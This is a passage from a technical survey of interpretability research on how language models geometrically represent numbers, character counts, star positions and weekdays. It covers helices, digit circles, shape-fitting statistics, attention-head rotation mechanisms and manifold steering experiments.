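*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) proposes a different description of the same kind of activations, with a separate circle for each digit. Levy and Geva trained probes, which are simple maps from activations to a property, on 1,800 numbers and tested them on 200 others. With one circle per decimal digit, the probes recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. In most other bases, accuracy was at most about 20%. Probes that used a single large circle for the whole number recovered it less than 1% of the time.

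Digit circles and the helix both represent the units digit on a period-10 circle, but they differ on the tens digit. With digit circles, 20 and 29 share a position on the tens circle, and 30 is a tenth of a turn further on. On the helix, the position changes gradually from 20 to 30. The test with numbers ending in 3 slightly favours the gradual version, at least in GPT-J.

Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama uses the digit circles. They moved one digit of a number to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325, and asked the model to add zero. The model gave exactly the expected answer in 10 to 15% of cases and came close in about half. A comparable edit along a straight line gave the exact answer in under 1% of cases, so the circles matter, but the model may well represent the same number in other ways too.

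Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many weak rules that each add a little to the right answer, rather than a single algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models and found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough for accurate arithmetic. They then plotted each neuron's activity against the two numbers in the problem. One Llama neuron, for example, is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the top neurons to rules of this kind. The criterion was fairly loose, since a neuron counted as a match if the problems on which it is most active overlapped by more than 60% with those the rule covers.

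Both descriptions can fit the same neuron. A neuron that is active when both numbers are odd, one of the examples Nikankin and colleagues give, also responds to the wave with period 2. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found a direct link between the two descriptions in Llama-3.1-8B. It identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's total, that account for most of the layer's contribution to addition. Switching them off reduced accuracy from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with its own period. Individually, these neurons seem to follow rules about odd numbers or final digits, but the sum of a group's outputs gives the answer's position on a circle.

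Feucht and colleagues also offer a clue about the missing step. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two separate readings of its input, which could supply the products that the trigonometric identity above needs. In questions about dates and times, 17 of the 28 neurons take one term of the sum from each reading. But in plain addition, both readings respond to both numbers, so these results don't yet show that Llama uses the identity. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out that exact and heuristic calculation may coexist in one model, and these experiments don't rule that out.

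Longer sums produce a different shape altogether. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, three ten-digit numbers to add, and examined the last layer as the model wrote each digit of the answer. The activations formed ten clusters, one for each digit the model was about to write, and each cluster had three strands, for a carry of 0, 1 or 2. Wen and colleagues describe position along a strand with an equation for "carry potential":

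Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the total of the next column to the right, r₂ the total of the one after that, and so on. If the next two columns add up to 14 and 11, Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and rounding down gives the correct carry of 1. Their model of errors adds random noise to Φ before the rounding. It implies that most mistakes occur when Φ is close to a whole number and that the digit is then wrong by one, as they observed. GPT-J's errors of ten and Qwen's errors of one digit fit different equations, and neither equation would have been a good guide to the other model's task.

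### Comparing shapes by their distances

Kantamneni and Tegmark chose their formula after inspecting the data. Tiblias and colleagues instead start from a list of candidate shapes and score each one with supervised multi-dimensional scaling. Each shape is expressed as a distance function d(y, y′), which gives how far apart two values would be if the shape were right. For example, if dates run from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December, the dates at 0.05 and 0.95 are 0.9 apart on a line. On a circle of radius 1 they are 2 sin(0.1π), or 0.62, apart, because the shorter route crosses New Year. If dates form unordered clusters, any two different dates are 1 apart. The other four candidates are a semicircle, a circle with distances counted in steps, and versions of the line and the semicircle on a logarithmic scale.

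The method first places the values so that their distances match d as well as possible. It then finds the matrix W that best maps the real activations to those places in three dimensions. On held-out activations, it computes the stress

S = Σ(‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²,

where the sums run over all pairs of activations. Stress is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if W sends everything to the same point. Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so higher scores are better.

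The fit needs testing on held-out data because the search uses at most 500 activations for each model and task, and each activation has thousands of dimensions. With more dimensions than points, some linear map W will send the training points almost anywhere, including onto a circle. On held-out sentences about durations, three models scored 2.17 to 2.60 with a line, and 0.47 to 0.52 when the researchers shuffled the values. But W may stretch some directions greatly and ignore others, so a high score means that a linear map can extract the shape, which may make up only a small part of the activation.

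The shape that fit best depended on the question as well as the quantity. With the same dates in the text, the activations at the end of the prompt formed a circle when the model had to say who did something first, and clusters when it had to say who did it in a given season. An equation for "dates" is therefore incomplete if it leaves out which token the activations came from and which question the model was asked.

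Tiblias and colleagues warn that different shapes often get similar scores, and suggest that some of these close scores may reflect several geometries in the same model. They repeated each comparison many times and accepted a winner only if it differed significantly from every alternative. Where this left ties, they resampled the results 500 times. Resampling can show that a ranking is stable, but it adds no new observations, and the true shape may not be among the seven tested.

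To test whether the model uses the shape, they added noise to the dimensions that hold it. Accuracy fell even when they added noise to only two dimensions. The effect was weaker in later layers, perhaps because the model had already copied the information to other tokens. Clean shapes also appeared in models that could barely do the task. Across the three Llama models that beat chance, the quality of the shape correlated with accuracy at about 0.5. There was no correlation across the three models in the main analysis, two of which did no better than chance.

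### Four claims about one shape

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, argue that researchers often conflate four claims: that a concept can be decoded from the activations, that the activations form a particular shape, that the shape belongs to that concept rather than a related one, and that the model's output depends on it. In November 2026 they published separate tests of all four, using the three models in which Kantamneni and Tegmark had found the helix. The models added and multiplied numbers up to 99, and the tests cover only problems that the model solved.

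They tested 108 concepts, including the two numbers, their digits, carries and parity. They call each combination of concept, model, task, layer and way of preparing the activations a cell. In their running example, 23 × 17 = 391, the concept might be the units digit of the answer, 1.

The test of decodability averages the activations for each value of a concept, such as the ten possible units digits, and looks for directions in which these averages differ more than they do when the values are randomly shuffled. Before any special preparation of the activations, 89% of the cells passed. Shared directions weaken this result, because a probe for one concept may succeed by detecting another. About 80% of pairs of concepts in addition, and 90% in multiplication, overlapped more than chance would predict.

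For shape, Kumar and colleagues compare six named curves with a baseline, a cubic polynomial with no repeating part. They score each by its Bayesian evidence, which is the probability of the observed activations averaged over all the constants the formula could have. A formula with more terms can produce more kinds of data, so it gives any one kind a lower probability. Extra terms raise the evidence only if they improve the fit enough to outweigh this. They select a shape only if its log evidence exceeds the baseline's by at least 5 nats (natural-log units), which makes the activations about 150 times more probable under the shape than under the baseline. For concepts with six or fewer values, the threshold is 10 nats, or a factor of about 22,000.

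In 338 comparisons, the winner also led the runner-up by a clear margin and passed checks on held-out error and stability. All 338 selected a ribbon or a torus. The ribbon is a helix whose radius changes with the value. If s is the value rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and ω sets the period, its terms are

s, cos ωv, sin ωv, s·cos ωv and s·sin ωv.

Without its last two terms, the ribbon is a plain helix with one period. The torus combines two circles with different periods, and it fit best mostly for remainders such as the units digit, which repeat without any overall trend. Kumar and colleagues consider this a refinement of the helix account. However, their list did not include the four-period helix, so the extra terms in the ribbon could be making up for missing periods. For the most central concepts, the median lead over the cubic polynomial baseline in these 338 comparisons was 10,866 nats.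 This is overwhelming evidence against the cubic, but it does not show whether the ribbon would fit better than a four-period helix.

The third test, ownership, checks whether a concept's shape could be a by-product of a related concept. In 23 × 17, for example, the product 3 × 7 = 21 determines the last digit of the answer, so a circle for that digit could come from the representation of 21. Before running the experiment, Kumar and colleagues listed such related concepts for 46 of the 108 concepts. They then removed the related concepts' directions from the activations and fitted the shapes again. They call a shape owned if its lead over the baseline grew, and inherited otherwise. Of the 1,330 cells with a verdict, 253 (19%) were owned and the rest were inherited.

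This rule is strict. A shape whose lead fell from 5,000 nats to 4,000 would count as inherited, even though most of the evidence for it remained. Some verdicts also follow from the arithmetic. For example, the units digit of a product depends entirely on other listed concepts, and its shape was inherited in all 30 of its cells. So "81% inherited" does not mean that 81% of the shapes are illusions. However, none of the 217 shapes for carries and answer digits was owned, so finding a circle with a probe for carries is poor evidence that the model has a circle for carries.

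In the last test, Kumar and colleagues replaced part of the activation at the "=" sign with its average and measured the loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell by 12.6 percentage points on average when they did this in all the directions that a probe uses, and by 7.7 points, or 61% as much, when they used only the directions that the shape occupies (at most five). The proportion varied from 32% for addition in Llama to 70% for addition in GPT-J. Owned shapes affected the output in 41% of cells and inherited ones in 42%. As with the noise tests, these results are not evidence for a ribbon over another curve in the same dimensions. Moving the activation along the curve, as manifold steering does, would test the shape more directly.

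Only 46 of the 1,330 cells passed all four tests. These come from 26 combinations of model, task, layer and concept, because the same combination can pass under more than one way of preparing the activations. Kumar and colleagues consider the count conservative. The tests can select only from the shapes on the list, and a shape counts as owned only relative to the related concepts included in the comparison. The tests also cover only the "=" token, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark's strongest evidence for the helix comes from the tokens of the numbers themselves.

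### A sphere for the night sky

All of these equations describe curves, where one number gives the position, but a place on a globe or in the night sky needs two numbers. Tiblias and colleagues tried several two-dimensional shapes for cities, and a sphere scored highest in all three models. It scored 2.14 to 2.29, compared with 1.98 to 2.12 for the runner-up. In July 2026, Berdnikov and Liokumovich reported in *Sky sphere representation in language models* that the models represent stars on a sphere, which the theory of Storan, Tolias and Miolane also predicts.

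A star's position on the sky has two coordinates, right ascension α and declination δ, which work like longitude and latitude. The corresponding point on a sphere of radius 1 is

(cos δ cos α, cos δ sin α, sin δ).

Berdnikov and Liokumovich used 85 bright stars, all 88 constellations and 15 other objects such as the Andromeda Galaxy. They put each name into 25 unfinished sentences that don't mention coordinates, such as "the closest constellation to X is". They fitted a linear map from the main PCA components of the activations to the three numbers above. To test the map, they left out one object at a time, fitted the map to the other 187, and predicted the position of the missing one.

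This held-out test is demanding because the map is fitted without the value it predicts. In six of seven open models, with 32 to 235 billion parameters, the predictions at best explained between 65% and 85% of the variance, with a median error between 12° and 21°. Random guesses would have a median error of 90°, and a typical constellation has a radius of 10° to 15°, so the predictions are usually in the right part of the sky but not at the exact spot.

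They also tested two other shapes, a flat star chart and a three-dimensional model of space. On a flat chart, the left and right edges are far apart even though they meet in the sky, but the distances between activations showed no sign of such a break. In a three-dimensional model, more distant stars should lie further from the centre, but they found no consistent relation with distance. Constellations lay further from the centre than stars, a difference that the equation for a perfect sphere does not include.

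It is unclear what the models use the sphere for. It was strong only in prompts about which objects are near each other in the sky, and it almost vanished from the main components in sentences about a star's age or discovery. The models can also output the coordinates of stars far more accurately than the sphere would allow. The seventh model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had the weakest sphere, yet when asked directly, it gave positions accurate to within 1° for over 70% of the objects. Berdnikov and Liokumovich did not intervene on the activations, so their result concerns only what can be decoded from them and what shape it has.

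### What a good fit licenses

A formula that fits held-out values justifies a prediction about the activation at a certain layer and token, for a certain range of values. Some of the evidence in this literature does not justify even that. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, but also in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, which involves no network. They trained a transformer and an LSTM (an older type of language model) on the same text. The LSTM had the larger peak at period 10, but a linear probe predicted the last digit from it no better than chance. A probe on the transformer scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

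Fu and colleagues explain the result by noting that a peak at period 10 measures how far apart the average activations are for numbers ending in 0, in 1, and so on. A linear probe for the last digit also needs the activations within each group to lie close together, and in the LSTM they were so spread out that the groups overlapped. The paper proves that such a probe can work only if there is a peak, but that even an arbitrarily large peak doesn't guarantee that it will. Kantamneni and Tegmark's case for the helix therefore depends much more on their patching results than on the Fourier peaks that suggested the formula.

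An equation may fit a model's activations closely and still be too inaccurate to reproduce what the model does with them. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number representations, and it accounted for 99.7% of the variance. When they added numbers by adding their positions on the line, they got the right result less than 20% of the time for answers below 100, while GPT-J is right more than 80% of the time. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on the line that an error of 0.3% of the variance is enough to mistake one for another.

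A fit may also not hold beyond the values tested. GPT-J's main direction of variation has a sharp break at 100, so the formula for two-digit numbers can't be assumed to hold at 101. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) reports that training can improve the number information in a model's activations while its accuracy collapses on sums with more digits.

The hardest inference is from shape to computation, and Feucht and colleagues show how it can fail. When Llama-3.1-8B is asked what month is six months after August, it has a good circle of months at the word "August", but it does not seem to calculate by moving six places round that circle. The calculation happens at the end of the prompt, in layer 18, and a circle of months does not reliably appear at that position until layers 22 to 25. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the layer-18 activation into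 an ordinary addition problem, the model answered with the plain sum (here 6 + 8 = 14) or that sum plus 100 in over 60% of cases, and never with a month. The extra 100 makes sense because the periods in layer 18 all divide 100, so 14 and 114 share a position on every circle.

They also edited the layer-18 activation using waves fitted to ordinary addition. For "four months after March", changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June, and such edits worked across months, weekdays and hours. They had to make the edits ten times stronger than the natural signal, which suggests that later layers also use something other than the waves. Even so, the equation for the circle of months fits the activation at "August" but does not correctly describe how Llama adds six to it.

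## Tuning curves and projections in a study of character counting

A formula can fit a network's activations at one token without explaining the calculation, as with Llama's circle of months. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) followed a calculation further in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, breaks lines of text at a fixed width. They worked at Anthropic, which made the model, so they could examine its weights and activations.

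### The task and the text

Language models train on a lot of text with lines of limited width, which is common in source code, old emails and court rulings. To predict the next token in such text, a model has to work out when the line is full. This is awkward because the input is a sequence of token numbers that don't indicate how long each token is, and it doesn't explicitly include the line width.

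The study's main example is a passage with lines of at most 50 characters. The last line so far, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42 characters, which leaves 8. The next word, "aluminum", needs 10 with the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model should start a new line. In a second version, the element has atomic number 50. The next word is then "tin", which fits because it needs only 4 characters with the space before it.

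Gurnee and colleagues took varied prose, removed the line breaks and put new ones at the last word boundary within a fixed width. The widths ranged from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5. By the third line of a passage, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width. Because the researchers had inserted the breaks, they knew the character count at every token. They define this count as the number of characters since the last break, including the token's own.

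### Ten tuning curves

The study takes its features from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that reads several layers at once. The crosscoder's dictionary has 10 million features. The first clue came from the attribution graph for the "aluminum" passage. An attribution graph shows which features raise or lower the activity of others on one input. This one included two features that seemed to be active at particular distances into a line, one at roughly 35 to 55 characters and the other at roughly 45 to 65.

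To find more such features, the researchers grouped tokens by character count and averaged each feature's activity within each group. They then looked for features whose averages changed smoothly and by a large amount from one count to the next, and found ten. A feature's tuning curve plots its averages against the character count.

An explainer model could correctly label all ten features "position in the line", but the curves also show that the features overlap, with two of them active at most counts. Of the two features in the example, only the first is active at 40 characters, both are active at 50, and only the second is active at 60. Where they overlap, their relative strengths narrow the count down further. Features with later peaks have wider curves, so the ten features together separate 10 characters from 15 better than 110 from 115. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to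 place cells, neurons in mammals that are active when the animal is at a particular spot, and point out that animal brains also represent larger numbers less precisely.

One might predict from the curves that a model makes bigger mistakes on wider lines. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found this in a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, but they suggest another reason, that wide lines may be rarer in the training text.

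Features are usually labeled by reading example texts, but this worked badly here. Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens of features related to line breaks and could not tell them apart until they ran them on text with known character counts. One family of features tracks how many characters were left over when a line ended early, which helps predict the next word because that word must have been too long to fit. In a list of examples, these would look only like "newline" features. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem in models with public weights. It found SAE features with hill-shaped tuning curves, including one in Llama-3.1-8B that peaks about 62 characters into the line, and compared them with existing automatic labels. The labels often sounded plausible but missed the features' role in counting.

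Tuning curves can also hide differences between features, because each curve averages over everything except the quantity on its axis. Gurnee and colleagues found three features that are all active between about 20 and 45 characters. One is active in lines of any width, one prefers wide lines, and one prefers positions close to the end of the line. Plotted against the character count alone, they would look nearly identical. The plotted curves also look smooth partly because they were selected for smoothness. But crosscoders of three different sizes had features with very similar ranges, so the pattern is not specific to one dictionary. This similarity also suggests that larger dictionaries do not cut the curve representing character count into smaller and smaller pieces, as Michaud and colleagues had feared they might.

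### A projection of 150 averages

The overlapping curves suggested that the features were tiling a continuous manifold. To look at the manifold directly, the researchers averaged the residual stream after layer 2 over all tokens with the same count, for each count from 1 to 150. They applied PCA to the 150 average vectors and found that six components held 95% of the variance. They showed these components in two plots, with three components in each. The averages follow a twisting curve that resembles a helix in the first plot and a more complicated twist in the second.

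The researchers then rebuilt the averages from the ten features alone and drew the result in the same plots. The rebuilt curve stays close to the original, with slight kinks near the directions of the individual features. Ten features are therefore enough to describe 150 positions, provided one uses how strongly each feature is active and not just which ones are active.

The 95% refers to differences between averages, and individual tokens are much messier. In Llama-3.1-8B, Todd and colleagues found that three components accounted for 96.8% of the variance among the averages, but an ideal helix accounted for only 69% of the variance among individual tokens.

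A linear probe on Haiku's residual stream after layer 1 predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. This result alone can't show whether Haiku stores the count along a straight line or a curve, because a linear probe only tests whether some weighted sum of the activation's entries rises steadily with the count. The points can vary in any way in the other dimensions. On a perfect helix, for example, a probe that reads position along the axis scores exactly 1.

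Even a curve that lies in a plane can score almost as well. If the counts were evenly spaced around a semicircle, with no noise, the best linear probe would measure position along the diameter, and its R² would be 96/π⁴, or about 0.986. A score close to this therefore doesn't show that the counts lie on a straight line.

### Why the curve ripples

The average vectors for nearby counts point in similar directions. As the difference between counts grows, the cosine similarity falls below zero, then rises above it again. Gurnee and colleagues call this "ringing", after the oscillations that follow a sharp peak in signal processing. The same pattern appears when they compare the directions of the ten features, or the weights of 150 probes that each detect one count.

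Their explanation starts from an ideal in which each count's vector is similar to its neighbours' and perpendicular to all the others. This is easy to achieve in 150 dimensions, but a network has many other things to represent, so fewer dimensions are available for the count. The best approximation in fewer dimensions keeps only the largest sine and cosine waves in the similarity pattern, and a few waves cannot add up to a single peak with a flat line on either side.

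A small case shows the effect. Place the counts at angles θ around a ring, to avoid the complication of end points, and represent each one in five dimensions as

v(θ) = (1, √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ, √2 sin 2θ)/√5.

Every vector has length 1, and the similarity of two vectors that are an angle Δ apart is

(1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ)/5.

This is 1 when Δ is zero and falls to 0 at 72°. It reaches its lowest value, −0.25, at about 104° and returns to 0 at 144°. The ringing is the final rise to 0.2 on the opposite side of the ring. In a three-dimensional plot, the second pair of waves appears as ripples in what would otherwise be a circle.

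The ripples are useful because they make the curve longer. Neighbouring points on the five-dimensional curve are about 1.4 times as far apart as they would be on a plain circle with vectors of the same length, so noise is less likely to make one count look like the next. A straight line would work much worse, because the vectors at its ends would have to be very long to keep 150 counts a fixed distance apart. Transformers also rescale activations to a standard length before each layer uses them, which leaves little besides their direction, and the directions of points on a straight line span at most 180 degrees.

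The researchers also ran a simulation in which 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere attract their six nearest neighbours on each side and repel all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve with the same ringing. This shows that ripples are a good solution to a packing problem, but it doesn't show that Haiku has them for that reason. Karkada and colleagues derive similar waves from the statistics of text, without any packing. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) proves that the waves arise whenever the similarity between points on a ring depends only on their distance, whatever the cause, so ringing in a plot fits either explanation.

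### Detecting the end of a line by rotation

To use its character count, the model must compare it with a line width, which it does with attention heads. The token for a line break carries the width of the line it ends, and these widths lie on a second curve. At each token, a head computes a vector called a query and takes its inner product with a vector called a key at every earlier token. The head copies information from the earlier tokens where this product is large.

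In the residual stream, the curves for count and width are poorly aligned, and the cosine similarity between a count and a width never exceeds about 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" whose weights rotate the curves so that a count almost coincides with a slightly larger width, giving a similarity close to 1. They found almost no such structure in a randomly chosen head from the same layer.

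With a single circle, the calculation fits on one line. Put count i at the angle ωi and width k at the angle ωk, and rotate the counts forward by ωε. The inner product is then

cos(ω(k − i − ε)),

which is largest when k − i = ε, that is, when exactly ε characters remain. The same rotation works for lines of any width. A head like this reads from the previous line break only when the current line is nearly full, and the extra waves in the real curves make the peak narrower.

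A straight line would not allow this. Linear maps can only stretch or shift a line, so the inner product would essentially multiply the count by the width. That product is 2,250 both for 45 characters in a 50-character line, which is almost full, and for 15 characters in a 150-character line, which has barely begun. A rippled curve works only if a rotation slides it along itself, as it does for curves built from sine and cosine waves. Such waves explain at most 10% less of the variance in Haiku's curve than the same number of PCA components do, even though they don't account for its widening ranges.

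A single boundary head gives only a rough estimate of the space left. For example, the first one the researchers describe produces similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining. Haiku has several such heads in the same layer, each with a different offset, and their outputs add up to an evenly spaced curve in two dimensions. The researchers predicted the other heads after finding the first, because a single head's output could not bend enough.

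The model also has to account for the length of the next word. About 90% of the way through the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next token lie in nearly perpendicular sets of dimensions, like the two axes of a graph. The "aluminum" passage is at the point (8, 10) and the "tin" passage at (8, 4), and the diagonal separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. If both numbers lay along the same axis, their sum would be the same for a 4-letter word with 8 characters left as for an 8-letter word with 4 characters left, even though only the first word fits.

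Gurnee and colleagues worked out the equivalent of the diagonal from averages and tested it on real text. Its AUC was 0.91, meaning that, given one token that should come before a line break and one that should not, it ranks them correctly 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from Haiku's predictions of the next word rather than the geometry.

Computing the character count is the messiest part of the mechanism, and no short equation in the study covers all of it. Five attention heads in the first layer produce most of the initial estimate. Each head attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens and then shifts to the recent tokens, which roughly indicates how many tokens the line contains. The head in effect multiplies that number by the average token length, about four characters, and corrects the result if the recent tokens are unusually long or short. Each head's output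 lies roughly along a straight ray, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added together. Heads in the second layer then refine the estimate.

### Testing the account

The researchers first removed the dimensions containing the character-count curve from the activations at one early layer, and removed random dimensions as a comparison. Without the curve's dimensions, Haiku's predictions got much worse when the next token was a line break and hardly changed otherwise. Like the noise test by Tiblias and colleagues, this is evidence that the model uses those dimensions, but not that the counts form a particular shape in them.

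A finer test moves the activation along the curve. At the end of the "aluminum" passage, where the count is 42, they replaced the activation a with

a − μ(42) + μ(c),

where μ(c) is the average activation for a count of c. They did this for a range of values of c, at the last two tokens and in three neighbouring layers. Changing c changed whether Haiku broke the line, even when they altered only the six dimensions in the projection. A similar edit to the number of characters remaining also worked.

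These edits test the curve far more directly than deletion does, but only in a single passage. They use a table of measured averages rather than an equation, so they do not test any formula for the curve. The averages also reflect anything else that tends to vary with the count, such as the number of words in the line so far.

Another test uses what the researchers call "visual illusions". They looked at the counting heads in other kinds of text and found that some read from the string "@@", which programmers' tools use to mark the start of a changed section of code. It makes sense to count from the marker there. They then put "@@" into the "aluminum" passage without changing the length of any line. The heads read from the marker as well as from the line break, and the insertion disrupted Haiku's prediction of a new line.

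To see how specific this was, they inserted 180 pairs of characters in the same places. Most pairs lowered the probability of a line break somewhat from 0.79, but a break usually remained the top prediction. A few pairs, mostly code-like strings such as ">>" and "||", lowered it much more. The pairs that drew the heads' attention away from the line break most strongly also tended to lower the probability most. The "@@" result is impressive because it came from a prediction about unfamiliar input. However, the prediction depended on knowing which tokens the heads read from, so it supports the account of the heads more than the account of the curve's shape.

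### The complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues describe the same computation in two ways. In the feature-by-feature account, some features track the character count, others track the line width, and together they activate features for the space remaining. These combine with features for the next word to activate "break predictor" features. The geometric account consists of a few curves, a rotation and a dividing plane. The researchers regard both descriptions of the counts as true, apart from small reconstruction errors.

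The geometric account is much shorter. If ten features for the count interact with, say, ten for the width, a reader of the feature account has a hundred pairs to consider, while the geometric account replaces them with one rotation and its offset. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "complexity tax" for the extra burden of understanding something correctly but in a needlessly complicated way. They did not test this on readers, so the claim that the geometry is simpler rests on their own experience of working with both accounts.

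Even so, they could not have started with the geometry. They had first tried to find the mechanism with probes and activation patching, with poor results. They trained probes for the wrong quantities, confusing the position in the line with the line's width, and did not expect the width to be represented only at line breaks. They learned from the features which quantities to look for and where.

The study describes the geometric route as "expensive in researcher time and potentially limited in scope". This route suits quantities that researchers already know and can measure at every token. A character count is ideal because a program can calculate it for any text. Nobody can yet do the same for qualities such as how formal a sentence is. The study uses features alone for the parts of the task that depend on meaning, such as choosing the word "aluminum".

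### One model and one task

Gurnee and colleagues chose a task that is common in training text and that Haiku performs well, which they think may be why the mechanism was so clear. The case therefore doesn't show how often researchers would find a mechanism this clear. They did not study how Haiku infers the line width from several earlier lines, how it handles uncertainty about the count, or what it does with words of more than one token. Outsiders can't study these questions in Haiku because Anthropic never released the weights and, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, retired the model on 19 February 2026.

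Results from other models support parts of the account. T-Tech wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and found smooth curves in several families of open models, though their depth and clarity varied. Linear probes did best in layers 3 to 18, depending on the model. In the stronger models, three components accounted for 94 to 98% of the variance among the averages, so their curves occupy fewer dimensions than Haiku's. The largest GPT-2 model predicted only 20% of the line breaks correctly, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 64%, which suggests that the training text matters more than size.

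Comparison by rotation also appears in another model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked it for sentences of a set length and found three attention heads that track how much of the sentence remains. Position and target length lie on two aligned curves, with the same ringing, and the heads are also active near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells. Two of the three authors had worked on the Haiku study, so this is not a fully independent check, but it does use a different company's model.

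Todd and colleagues' work on Llama-3.1-8B gives more reason for caution about the equation. They fitted a helix with a period of 155 to the character counts, so it turns about once over lines of up to 150 characters. When they extended the lines to 300 characters, the helix accounted for only 18% of the variance, because the real curve did not make a second turn. In lines of 150 characters, removing the three main PCA dimensions raised the average error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing the fitted helix's three dimensions had little effect at widths up to 150.

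They also trained Llama to bring its activations closer to the ideal helix, without training it on correct line breaks. Its average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. But training it towards evenly spaced points on a straight line reduced the error nearly as much, to 8.4. When they copied the improved helix coordinates back into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9, so most of the improvement came from changes outside the three dimensions that the equation describes.

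## The weekday circle: what a projection can hide

The character-count curve in Haiku runs through 150 measured averages, while the best-known circle in language models runs through only seven, one for each day of the week. Projections show the seven points in calendar order around a ring, but researchers disagree about whether the gaps between them represent anything.

### Finding the circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for features that need more than one direction. They call a feature irreducible if no choice of axes splits it into parts that vary independently, or into parts that are never active together. A place's latitude and longitude might be reducible, because they can vary independently. A circular feature is irreducible because one coordinate nearly determines the other, whichever way the axes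 point.

To find candidates in GPT-2 small, they grouped similar SAE directions and rebuilt each activation from one group at a time. In three of the 1,000 groups, weekdays, months and twentieth-century years respectively appeared in order around a circle. The plots use the PCA components that show the circle most clearly. These are usually the second and third because the first tracks the feature's intensity, so the full shape is closer to a cone. On a combined statistical measure of irreducibility, the three groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

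Engels and colleagues then asked models to complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of the 49 possible problems right and Llama 3 8B got 29. GPT-2 got 8, close to the 7 expected from random guessing, even though it has a clear circle.

For the two more capable models, they fitted a linear map from the activation at the weekday's token to the point (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)), where α is the number of the day. They then moved the activation to the formula's point for a different day and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a sentence about the other day. In Mistral, the plane from the SAE group worked nearly as well as one fitted to labelled prompts. The SAE plane still worked when they moved it from layer 8 to layer 6, where the fitted plane had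 no useful effect. These results are good evidence that the models use the position on the circle to work out the answer. They don't show that the models add by rotating around the circle, and Feucht and colleagues later found that Llama-3.1-8B does not.

They also tried 100 angles at distances from zero to twice the circle's radius, and concluded that Mistral encodes the day in the angle. However, they recorded only the highest-scoring day at each point, so their results cannot show whether an angle between two days' positions has a meaning of its own.

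Engels and colleagues acknowledged that their plots showed nothing between neighbouring days. They looked for intermediate points by giving Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", then projecting the layer-30 activations onto the plane of the unmodified weekdays. The early versions lay slightly towards the previous day and the late versions slightly towards the next. They took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously. They did not test phrases unrelated to time for comparison, or check whether the model used the shifts.

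### Steering along a fitted curve

In May 2026, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, by Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, strengthened the case for a continuous circle. Steering means changing an activation to shift the model's output in a chosen way, usually by moving the activation along a straight line. Manifold steering moves it along a fitted curve instead.

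Wurgaft and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1-8B with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged its layer-28 activations over all the questions with the same answer. They joined the seven averages with a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of one cubic polynomial between each pair of neighboring points. They fitted a second spline to the model's outputs in another space, where each point's coordinates are the probabilities of the seven days plus one entry for all other tokens.

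They then replaced the model's activation with 50 successive points on a path from one day to another. Along the spline, the probability moved through the days in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along a straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, because the line cuts across the middle of the circle. Steering along the spline also kept the outputs closer to the output curve, with a cumulative distance of 0.34 against 0.93 for the straight line on weekdays, and 0.36 against 1.09 on months. When the researchers instead searched for activations that would move the output along its own curve, the path they found was closer to the activation spline than to a straight line.

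These results show that a straight line is a poor route across the circle, and that the order of the days affects the output. They provide less evidence about the gaps between the days. Both splines interpolate between seven averages, so the "natural" output halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday is a guess. Bhalla and colleagues also found smooth changes in the output between the averages for Wednesday and Thursday, but they describe the word "manifold" as "partly convention" and "partly hope".

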